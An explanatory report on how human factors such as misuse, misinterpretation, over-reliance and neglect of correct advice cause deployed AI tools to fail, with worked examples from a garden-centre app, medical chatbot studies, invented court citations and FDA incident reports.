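# Human-factors causes of failure in deployed AI systems

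## Why accurate tools still give bad results

Human factors is the study of how people interact with the tools and systems around them, including a tool's design, its users' training and the place where they use it. High-hazard industries such as nuclear power, defence and transport have applied it for many years, according to *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021) from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. The field matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI tools only give advice, and a person decides what to do with it.

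Developers usually judge an AI tool by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the right answer on cases where the answer is already known. A tool can score well on this test and still give poor results in use, because its users may give it the wrong task, enter poor information, misread its answers, follow wrong answers or ignore right ones.

Suppose a garden centre puts an app on its advice desk. A customer brings in a sick tomato leaf, an adviser photographs it, and the app names the most likely disease. The maker tested the app on photographs of tomato leaves and found it right 90 times in 100. The garden centre's owner, however, cares about how often customers go home with the right advice. This is the joint accuracy of user and tool, meaning how often the final decision they reach together is right.

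The two can differ a good deal. Say that over 100 leaves the app is right about 90. The adviser accepts 80 of those answers and wrongly overrules the other 10. Of the app's 10 wrong answers, the adviser accepts 8 and corrects 2. The desk gives the right advice 82 times, eight fewer than the app would have managed alone. In general:

joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Here *a* is the accuracy of the model (the part of the tool that computes the answer), *r* is the share of its correct outputs that end in a correct decision, and *c* is the share of its wrong outputs that the user corrects. The maker's test measures only *a*. If the maker improves the app until it is right 95 times in 100 and the advisers behave as before, joint accuracy rises to about 85%. If the app stays as it is and the advisers act on 88 of its 90 correct answers, joint accuracy reaches 90%. Joint accuracy can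 even exceed the app's own accuracy if the advisers catch enough of its mistakes without rejecting its correct answers.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model, an AI system that produces text, to advise clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. This means that nobody could have inferred the effect on patients from the model's error rate, although it does not prove that the bad recommendations were harmless. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also point out that a correct recommendation can do harm if it sends more patients for referral than the clinics can see.

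### From the choice of task to the action

Seven steps lie between picking up the app and treating the plant, and the result can go wrong at each of them.

| Step | At the advice desk | One way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | The adviser decides to use the app on this plant | The plant is a rose, and the maker offers the app for tomatoes |
| Input | The adviser photographs the leaf | The photograph is dark and blurred |
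| Model output | The app computes a disease and a score | The photograph is clear, and the app still names the wrong disease |
| Display | The screen shows the answer | The screen cuts off the second most likely disease |
| Reading | The adviser works out what the screen means | The adviser takes "80%" to mean that the disease covers most of the plant |
| Reliance | The adviser decides how much weight to give the answer | The adviser accepts "blight" although the pot is full of water |
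| Action | The adviser hands over a treatment | The adviser agrees with the app and picks up the wrong bottle |

A typical accuracy test uses the right kind of leaf and a decent photograph, so the first two steps are already done correctly, and it leaves out the last four.

The later steps follow an account of device use that is much older than current AI. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (US FDA, 2016) describes a repeating cycle in which the user perceives information from a device, interprets it, makes a decision and acts, and the device then responds. The cycle also matters at the garden centre, where a customer who went home with the wrong spray comes back a fortnight later with a sicker plant, and the next photograph shows damage from the spray as well as the original disease.

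An error at one step can also cause errors at later steps. A blurred photograph can produce a wrong diagnosis, and anyone who sees only the screen will think the app failed. If the adviser passes the diagnosis on, the customer will think the adviser made the mistake. Real cases may not follow this order, since an adviser may skip a step, repeat one or catch a mistake halfway.

### The terms for what goes wrong

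The *intended use* of a tool is the task, users and conditions its maker specifies. A *model fault* is a wrong output from an adequate input within the intended use, as when the app misnames the disease in a clear photograph of a tomato leaf. *Misuse* means using the tool outside its intended use, knowingly or not. The adviser who photographs a rose misuses the app even if nothing on the screen mentions tomatoes.

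*Misinterpretation* means taking a correct output to mean something it does not. The adviser who reads "80%" as the extent of the disease makes this mistake. The app's accuracy cannot prevent it, because the mistake occurs after the app has produced its output.

*Over-reliance* means following a tool's wrong advice when the user could have done better without it. An adviser who accepts a tool's wrong diagnosis of a potted plant is over-relying on it if the pot is full of water and the adviser knows what waterlogging does to leaves. If the adviser had no means of telling blight from any other disease, accepting the diagnosis was bad luck. One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence, but a rushed adviser who never looks at the pot can over-rely on the tool without this bias.

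*Neglect of correct advice* is the opposite failure, in which the user rejects, overlooks or does not act on advice that is right. Other writers call it under-reliance or disuse. It draws less attention than over-reliance, but in the count above, the garden centre got 10 leaves wrong because the adviser neglected the tool's correct answers and 8 because the adviser accepted its wrong ones.

The broadest term is *use error*, which means an action or omission by a user that leads to a different result from the one intended or expected. The term comes from safety engineering for medical devices, where the standards avoid the older phrase "user error". According to notes to the definition, which the MHRA reproduces, a use error can result from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings, and the user may not know it has happened. The international standard, IEC's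 *Medical devices* (2020), describes use errors caused by inadequate usability as a growing cause for concern. It classes both correct use and use error as normal use, and separates them from "abnormal use", which means deliberate acts, such as sabotage, that no reasonable interface design could prevent. A manufacturer who follows the standard therefore has to expect use errors and design against them.

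The choice of term changes how people respond to an error. Suppose the app places "accept" right beside "retake photo" and the advisers keep pressing the wrong one. Calling this "user error" suggests retraining the advisers, while "use error" leaves the cause open, and moving a button may be enough to fix the problem. *Don't Blame the User*, a book chapter on usability tests, describes how naturally observers blame the user, especially when the observers have money or pride invested in the device.

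Factors other than interface design also cause failures. *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (2020) attributes some failures with alarms and decision aids to the accuracy of the algorithm and to how users adapt to a device over time. An adviser who has used the app for a year treats it differently from one who first used it this morning, even though the interface is the same.

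The boundary between use error and device failure is also awkward. The notes to the international definition exclude device malfunctions, while the FDA excluded only results "caused solely by device failure", which left room for events with both causes. The FDA's wording fits AI better. When the app names the wrong disease and the adviser follows it against the evidence in the pot, a model fault and over-reliance have both occurred, and correcting either one would have saved the plant. "Malfunction" is also an odd word for a predictive model's errors, since software that runs exactly as built will still be wrong about some leaves. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, reports that the new edition moves the definitions closer to the international standard and keeps the overall framework.

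### Where the ideas came from

Concern about these failures predates modern AI by decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the control rooms of industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. It draws on earlier studies and plant practice and reports no new experiment. The paper observes that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

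Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice sends it swinging above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a novice, and will have to take over when something unusual has already gone wrong. A sudden takeover also leaves no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this.

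Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than its operators, the operators also have no good way to check those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

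An advice tool is a milder case than a chemical plant, because the adviser at the garden centre handles every leaf and has time to think, but the point about skill still applies. Someone who diagnosed leaves by eye for twenty years can catch many of the app's mistakes, while a successor who has only ever used the app may catch very few. Bainbridge raised the same worry about industrial plants whose monitors were former manual operators. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give people so little practice.

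Fourteen years later, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley reviewed theory and experiments on people who operate automated systems, with cases from aviation and rail. They sorted the behaviour into four classes. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of the automation. *Abuse* is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard for the effect on human performance, which makes the operator's job a by-product of the machine. An owner who halves the time allowed per customer because "the app does the diagnosis now" commits abuse in this sense. The adviser then no longer has time to look in the pot and drifts into over-reliance.

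Older texts use the word "misuse" in different senses. Parasuraman and Riley used it to mean relying on automation too much. A 2007 European directive on medical devices used it for what the MHRA now interprets as use error.

They attribute disuse largely to false alarms, and in particular to designers who forget how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose the app also warns of a serious virus that infects 10 plants in every 1,000. It catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy plants, giving about 50 false warnings. Only 9 of roughly 59 warnings are correct. An adviser who learns from experience will start to dismiss them, and will eventually dismiss a real one. This is reasonable when most warnings are wrong, so telling advisers to be more vigilant would do little. The maker has to reconsider the trade-off between false warnings and missed infections.

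The same defect can also cause opposite reactions. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) applied the four classes to an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A controller who cannot understand a recommendation in the time available may ignore the assistant from then on, or accept its sequence without understanding it. This is a worked example with no measurements behind it, but it is useful to investigators because it shows that when some people in a team ignore a tool and others follow it blindly, both behaviours may come from a single problem with what the screen displays.

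### Over-reliance on a good tool and trust in a poor one

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) contrasts two cases. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. People may need to be less suspicious in cases like the paper mills, but whether they need to be more suspicious in cases like the *Royal Majesty* depends on how good the tool is.

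Suppose the adviser, working alone, would be right about 75 leaves in 100, and is equally good on the leaves the app gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the app is right about 90 leaves in 100, an adviser who always follows it is also right about 90. If the owner then tells the adviser to be warier, and the adviser replaces one in five of the app's answers, chosen at random, with their own, the score falls to 87. If the app is right about only 60 leaves in 100, the same random wariness raises the score from 60 to 63, and ignoring the app altogether raises it to 75.

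General suspicion therefore improves results with a poor tool but worsens them with a good one. Users of a good tool need help spotting which answers to doubt, such as a prompt to check the soil before accepting "blight" or a notice that the photograph is too dark. Users of a poor tool need to know its real accuracy, and its owner needs to fix it or withdraw it.

The causes also differ between good and poor tools. After a long run of right answers from a good tool, people come to see checking as wasted effort, and Bainbridge noted that operators stop monitoring a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. With a poor tool, people have usually had no chance to learn how bad it is. Few customers return to report that the plant died, and people may trust a confident manner in the absence of a record of success. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*,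 observe that the fluent prose of language models can hide a lack of real understanding, which is a particular problem for members of the public who type symptoms into a medical chatbot and lack the expertise to judge the reply.

The two situations look alike at the desk, because in both the adviser glances at the screen and accepts the answer. To tell them apart, the owner has to find out how often the app is right about the leaves customers bring in, photographed the way the advisers photograph them. The maker's 90% figure doesn't establish how accurate the app is under those conditions.

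## Deciding whether the model or its use was at fault

A customer returns a dead tomato plant to a garden centre. A diagnosis app had identified blight and the adviser had sold a spray for it, but a laboratory later found a virus, which no spray can cure. To decide whether to complain to the app's maker or change how the advice desk works, the owner needs to know what answer the app gave, what answer it would have given with a better photograph, and what the adviser did with the answer.

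### The procedure

The investigator defines what counts as correct before looking at what anyone did, because the right answer tends to look obvious to someone who knows the outcome. Ideally, the standard comes from experts who have seen neither the tool's output nor the user's decision. The output and the decision need separate standards. Here, the correct output is "virus" and the correct decision is to destroy the plant. Borderline cases also need a rule in advance. If the app lists three diseases and the virus comes third, some people would call that output right and others wrong, and that judgment affects whether the model or the user is blamed.

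The investigator then recovers the input as the model received it, the version of the model that ran, and the screen the user saw. The app may crop or compress a photograph before analysing it, the maker may have updated the model since the visit, and the screen may have cut off part of the answer. With a chatbot, the input also includes earlier messages, any hidden instructions from the company that runs it, and any documents it looked up. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that incident reports in healthcare record the product and version, intended use, setting, state of the input, output and its uncertainty, the user's response, and the action that followed. Without the version and the input, nobody can repeat the event. Intended use matters too, because a wrong answer about a rose is not a model fault if the maker offers the app only for tomatoes.

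Investigators next replay the case by running the same version of the model again, starting with the original input. An ordinary image classifier normally gives the same answer every time for the same image, so a different answer probably means that the version, the settings or the recovered photograph is not the one used that day.

After that, the investigator runs the model again on a complete input, such as a sharp photograph of the same leaf or, with a chatbot, the same message with the missing facts added. If the output is still "blight", the evidence points to a model fault. If it is now "virus", the poor photograph made the difference, although the app also accepted a photograph too dark to use. It is best to change one thing at a time, because an investigator who adds missing symptoms and rewords the question at once cannot tell which change mattered.

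The last step is to compare the recorded output with what the user did. If the app had correctly identified a virus, the failure came later, perhaps in the screen display, the adviser's reading of it or the choice of spray.

### Why a generative model needs many replays

The language model behind a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes an experiment at TU Berlin in which researchers asked ChatGPT the same health question several times and kept the least urgent answer. Because the answers varied, this raised accuracy by four percentage points on average, and by as much as 14 points in cases that needed only self-care.

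Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30% of its replies to a particular message. A single replay will look fine 70% of the time, and an investigator who stops there will wrongly clear the model. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 10% of replies, an investigator needs 29 replays, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If 60 replays produce no failure, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 5%.

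The recorded reply is still the evidence of what happened to this user. The replays show how typical that reply was, and they let the investigator compare how often the model fails on the original message and on the complete one. If the failure rate drops from 60% to 2% with the complete message, the missing facts mattered a great deal, but if it drops only to 55%, they hardly mattered.

A whole conversation is harder to repeat, because the user's second message responded to the model's first reply and may no longer make sense if that reply changes. An investigator can instead keep the recorded conversation fixed up to a given point and regenerate only the next reply.

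Results for one model do not carry over to another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems and found that GPT-5.5 gave the most consistent answers on repeated tests. All three still sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

### Comparing the output with the decision

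Each case falls into one of four groups. The counts below come from the garden centre's 100 leaves.

| Output | Final decision | Leaves | What this shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 | Nothing went wrong with this diagnosis | Whether the app helped, since the adviser may have known the answer already |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | The failure came after the output | Whether the adviser rejected the answer, misread it, never saw it or picked up the wrong bottle |
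| Wrong | Right | 2 | The wrong output did not spoil the decision | Whether the adviser spotted the mistake or was ignoring the app anyway |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Nobody corrected the output | Whether the input was adequate, and whether the adviser would have done better alone |

The bottom row does not by itself show over-reliance, because the app did not mislead an adviser who would have said "blight" without it. To tell whether the app changed the diagnosis, the investigator needs either the adviser's own diagnosis from before the app answered or a comparison with people who work without the app. Measures of reliance start from these same counts.

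The two leaves that the adviser rescued are easy to overlook because no customer complained, but they are worth collecting because they can expose model faults before anyone loses a plant.

### A worked example: medical chatbots and the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that allows much of this analysis in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three large language models (LLMs), GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. They collected 600 responses from each of the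 four groups.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the plausible conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the same questions directly. Finally, they searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

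| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one in conversation | User's final answer included one | Loss before the output | Loss after the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 29.0 points | over 31.2 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 32.2 points | over 32.5 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 17.6 points | over 38.7 points |

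In about a third of the conversations, GPT-4o never named a relevant condition, so the user had none to ignore. Close to half of the loss between the first and third percentages for GPT-4o had already happened by the time the model replied. Someone who saw only those two percentages might miss this and conclude that users had ignored good advice.

The drop between the model's output and users' final answers is a net figure, because some users may have thought of a relevant condition that the model never mentioned. At most 53% of the people who saw a relevant condition from GPT-4o put one in their final answer (34.5 divided by 65.7), and the share is lower if any users thought of one the model hadn't mentioned.

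It isn't clear that the remaining users neglected correct advice. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. A stricter standard that required the model's first suggestion to be relevant might have attributed some of these failures to the model.

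The models did much worse at choosing the level of care, even when given the whole scenario. GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Participants using a chatbot chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases. For GPT-4o, the model's own errors on a complete input account for about 35 percentage points of lost accuracy, and having people use the model accounts for at least another 20.

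### Who lost the information

The obvious explanation for the first loss is that users left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in 7 of those 16, so in at least nine conversations the model never received all the necessary information. One user appears to have withheld information deliberately to test the model's suggestions against it.

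The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. Two replies focused on a single unimportant term, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In another conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two conversations with GPT-4o show how hard it can be to divide the blame between the model and the user. Both users had the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues treat the pair as an example of inconsistency.

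An investigator could test how much that detail mattered by running the first message 60 times as sent and 60 times with "suddenly" added. Even if the word alone changed the model's answer, that would not clear the model of fault, because the symptoms in the first message can also indicate meningitis and the model could have asked how the headache began.

Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old outpatient study of 80 new patients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models in the Oxford experiment had the knowledge to ask questions but lacked the objective of doing so. Training teaches a model to continue the text it is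 given, which does not teach it to detect missing information.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The users described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information through follow-up questions or a minimum number of exchanges. An answer counted as accurate if the participant's reported diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. On average, the four versions that drew out more information had 27.6% higher accuracy than the user-led one. This is good evidence that developers can prevent some of the errors that occur when users leave out relevant information. The study doesn't show whether people made better decisions after reading the suggestions, because the researchers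 scored only the suggestions themselves.

Telling a model to ask questions may not make it interview well. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the most common gap for most models was failing to cover past medical history, and nearly all models mishandled uncertain answers more than 90% of the time.

The control group's results are also evidence that members of the public were not simply bad at the task. Most of the group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the NHS site. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, well above any of the chatbot groups. The study found no significant difference between people with and without a chatbot in choosing the level of care.

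### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted the failures

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow, so Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for testing with users. One was to give the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but for some scenarios a model scored above 80% on the related questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

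They also ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient in place of a human participant. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The researchers checked whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for real people. They found no relationship for naming conditions and only a weak one for choosing the level of care. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

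Replays can therefore isolate the model's part in a failure, but an investigator still has to watch real people to learn about theirs.

### Acted symptoms and old models

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, so they felt no pain and had nothing at stake. It is hard to know which way this biases the result. People who are ill can answer questions about their own bodies that a written scenario does not cover, but they may also be frightened and leave things out. The control group had the same artificial task and still named more conditions, so acting alone cannot explain the gap between the groups. *SymptomAI* used people's own symptoms and also found that user-led conversations did worse.

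The age of the models is a more serious problem. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and chatbots have improved a lot since. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance and leave open whether better models would do better with real users. When given the complete scenario, GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure only slightly. Gains with real users would have to come from models asking better questions and giving clearer answers, and newer models may well do both.

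Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with human users and the models of late 2026. A similar trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compares the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with a search engine. Its registry record lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the results do not seem to be out.

A more recent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, tested only the chatbot's output. According to Pulse, a news site for health professionals, US researchers found that the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. The evaluation also found that recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played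 down the symptoms. It suggests that substantial model faults persisted after GPT-4o, but it can't show how much accuracy is now lost when people use the chatbot. The percentages from 2024 are best read as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for current chatbots.

### Invented court citations

Court filings that cite cases invented by a chatbot are a clearer example of joint fault. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" If legal research is within the chatbot's intended use, an invented case is a model fault, because nothing in a request for real cases calls for a fake one. Filing the citation unchecked is over-reliance,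 because looking it up would show that the case does not exist. Either a better model or a quick search would have kept the fake cases out of court.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 1,459 decisions when Fortune (2026) reported on it in May, and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, though Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

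The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would bring it to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Some of the latest drop may be due to delay, since courts take time to notice a false citation and rule on it.

These are counts, not rates. Of the four groups above, the database covers only the one where the output and the decision were both wrong, and only the cases a court noticed. It leaves out every invented citation that a lawyer caught before filing. Sobel, Liu and Park, in *A Typology of Typos*, tried to measure the rate in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. Their first explanation is that humans are bad at citation. Someone who finds a wrong citation therefore cannot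 assume that a chatbot produced it.

In *State v. Smith*, on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided who was responsible for checking a brief's citations without establishing their origin. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted checking too little and could not explain where the citations came from, but denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that rested on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

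Courts elsewhere take a similar view. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling. The judge warned against relying on unchecked AI output.

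Some of these users may not have meant to consult a chatbot. A blog post, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Cause, responsibility and the best place for a correction

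An event can have several causes, and a change in any one of them would have changed the result. Responsibility depends on who had a duty to prevent the result under the law, a contract or the rules of a profession. A patient who forgets to mention a symptom and a lawyer who files an unchecked citation both contribute to a bad outcome, but only the lawyer had a professional duty to check. A maker that calls a failure "user error" may be assigning responsibility while appearing to report a cause.

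A correction should go wherever it would prevent the most failures for the least effort, and it may need to come from someone who did nothing wrong. In one American case, lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared across eight court filings. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer who used the AI tool mistakenly believed it was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked citations itself. A penalty may be fair, but it won't help the next lawyer who believes the same thing, whereas a plain notice on the screen that the tool does not check citations might help.

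The right correction also depends on the kind of error. Hicks points out that a free lookup tool can catch a citation to a case that does not exist, but it takes a careful reader to notice that a real case does not support the point it is cited for. Identifying an overturned case requires a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have set a decision aside. Recognizing an argument that subtly harms the client requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

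For healthcare, Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace a failure through five stages and assign people and possible responses to each.

| Stage | What can happen | Who answers for it | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | The data, the measurements or the model's target are flawed | Developer or data steward, and the clinical owner | Hold deployment and revise the data |
| AI behaviour | The model gives a wrong, unstable or overconfident output | Developer and the organisation that deploys the tool | Restrict use or go back to an earlier version |
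| Human and workflow response | Staff accept, question, delay, ignore or verify the output | Workflow owner, human-factors and clinical leaders | Clarify roles, adjust alerts, redesign the work |
| Decision or system effect | Tests, referrals, treatment or waiting times change | Clinical service, operations, and quality and safety staff | Adjust the threshold for referral or add capacity |
| Downstream harm | Patients suffer injury, delay or unequal treatment | Safety and AI governance staff, system owner, developer | Contain the problem, report it, withdraw the tool |

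In the third stage of Sebin and Karaman Sebin's scheme, those who design and lead the work are responsible for the response, not the individual clinician who accepted a bad recommendation. The courts put the duty on the individual lawyer. The two approaches can coexist because a hospital wants to prevent the next error, while a court must deal with the person in front of it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that no prospective study has yet tested their scheme.

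Suppose the replays in the garden centre case show that the app identifies the virus correctly in a well-lit photograph but labels it "blight" in a dark one. Then the dim corner where the adviser took the photograph is one cause, and the app's failure to reject a dark picture is another. The garden centre probably owes the customer a refund, and the cheapest fix is a lamp over the desk.

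## Learning from incident reports and accident investigations

Replaying a case can explain one failure, but an investigator needs many cases to learn which failures recur. Incident reports are often the only source of those cases. For medical devices in the United States, the FDA collects reports in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties, while patients and clinicians may report voluntarily.

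### Coding the reports

Researchers sort reports into categories, which they call coding, before counting them. They first decide which reports to include. MAUDE does not mark which devices use AI, so researchers have to check each device's approval documents and marketing material. They then give each report one code for its consequence and another for its cause. The size of a failure does not determine how much harm it causes, since even a small slip can kill someone. A coder who knows that a patient died may also look harder for someone to blame.

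The codes need written definitions, including one for reports that contain too little information. Two people should code every report separately and then compare. Their raw rate of agreement can flatter them when one category dominates. If each coder labels 90% of the reports "device problem", they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

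κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Coders who agree on 90% of these reports score (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, which is mediocre given that perfect agreement scores 1.

Many coding schemes allow only one cause per report, usually the one the coder thinks mattered most. This makes the totals easy to add up, but it leaves out part of the explanation in cases such as the invented court citations, where the model and the user both failed. An investigator working on a single tool can record every contributing cause and let the percentages add up to more than 100.

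### 266 reports on devices that use machine learning

In a study published in 2023, Australian health-informatics researchers coded 266 MAUDE reports, filed between January 2015 and October 2021, about 25 medical devices that use machine learning. They found a hazard, something that could do harm in other circumstances, in 66% of the reports and actual harm in 16%. They separated device problems, which are technical failures anywhere in the equipment, from use problems, which arise from how people used the device or what they used it for.

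| Main cause | Reports | Reports with patient harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use problem | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Device problem | 248 | 33 | 13% |

Harm was 4.2 times as common among the use problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

Few of the 248 device problems had much to do with AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and typical device problems were mechanical, such as the arm that holds the X-ray tube moving on its own, a part breaking off, or a scan stopping halfway. Algorithm errors were the main cause in only 25 reports, so use problems were nearly as common as algorithm errors, even though they made up just 7% of all reports.

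The difference in harm is not due to the mammography machine. The researchers' list of injuries links 26 of the 43 harmful events to it. If nearly all the reports about the machine were of device problems, about 11% or 12% of the device problems with other equipment harmed a patient, close to the 13% in the table.

Eleven of the use problems were mistakes in operating a device, such as wrong settings or a badly positioned patient. In the other seven, people used a device for an unintended purpose or against its instructions. Five of these seven involved people who had heart attacks while a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm.

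Reporting rules may account for much of the 4.2 ratio. Manufacturers must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but a harmless use error involves no malfunction and will often go unreported. Suppose users make 100 errors and 10 of them injure someone. If people report all 10 injuries but only 8 of the 90 harmless errors, the file will contain 18 use errors, 56% of them harmful, although the true share is 10%. Nobody knows how close these figures are to the real ones. The reports do establish that use problems injure patients, so investigators should not dismiss use problems because few are reported.

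### Why the reports cannot give a failure rate

The number of reports about a device depends on at least three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

Suppose device A has 200 failure reports and device B has 20. If hospitals used A a million times and reported half of its failures, it failed 400 times, a rate of 0.04%. If they used B 10,000 times and reported a tenth of its failures, it failed 200 times, a rate of 2%. B is then 50 times as likely to fail per use, even though it has a tenth as many reports.

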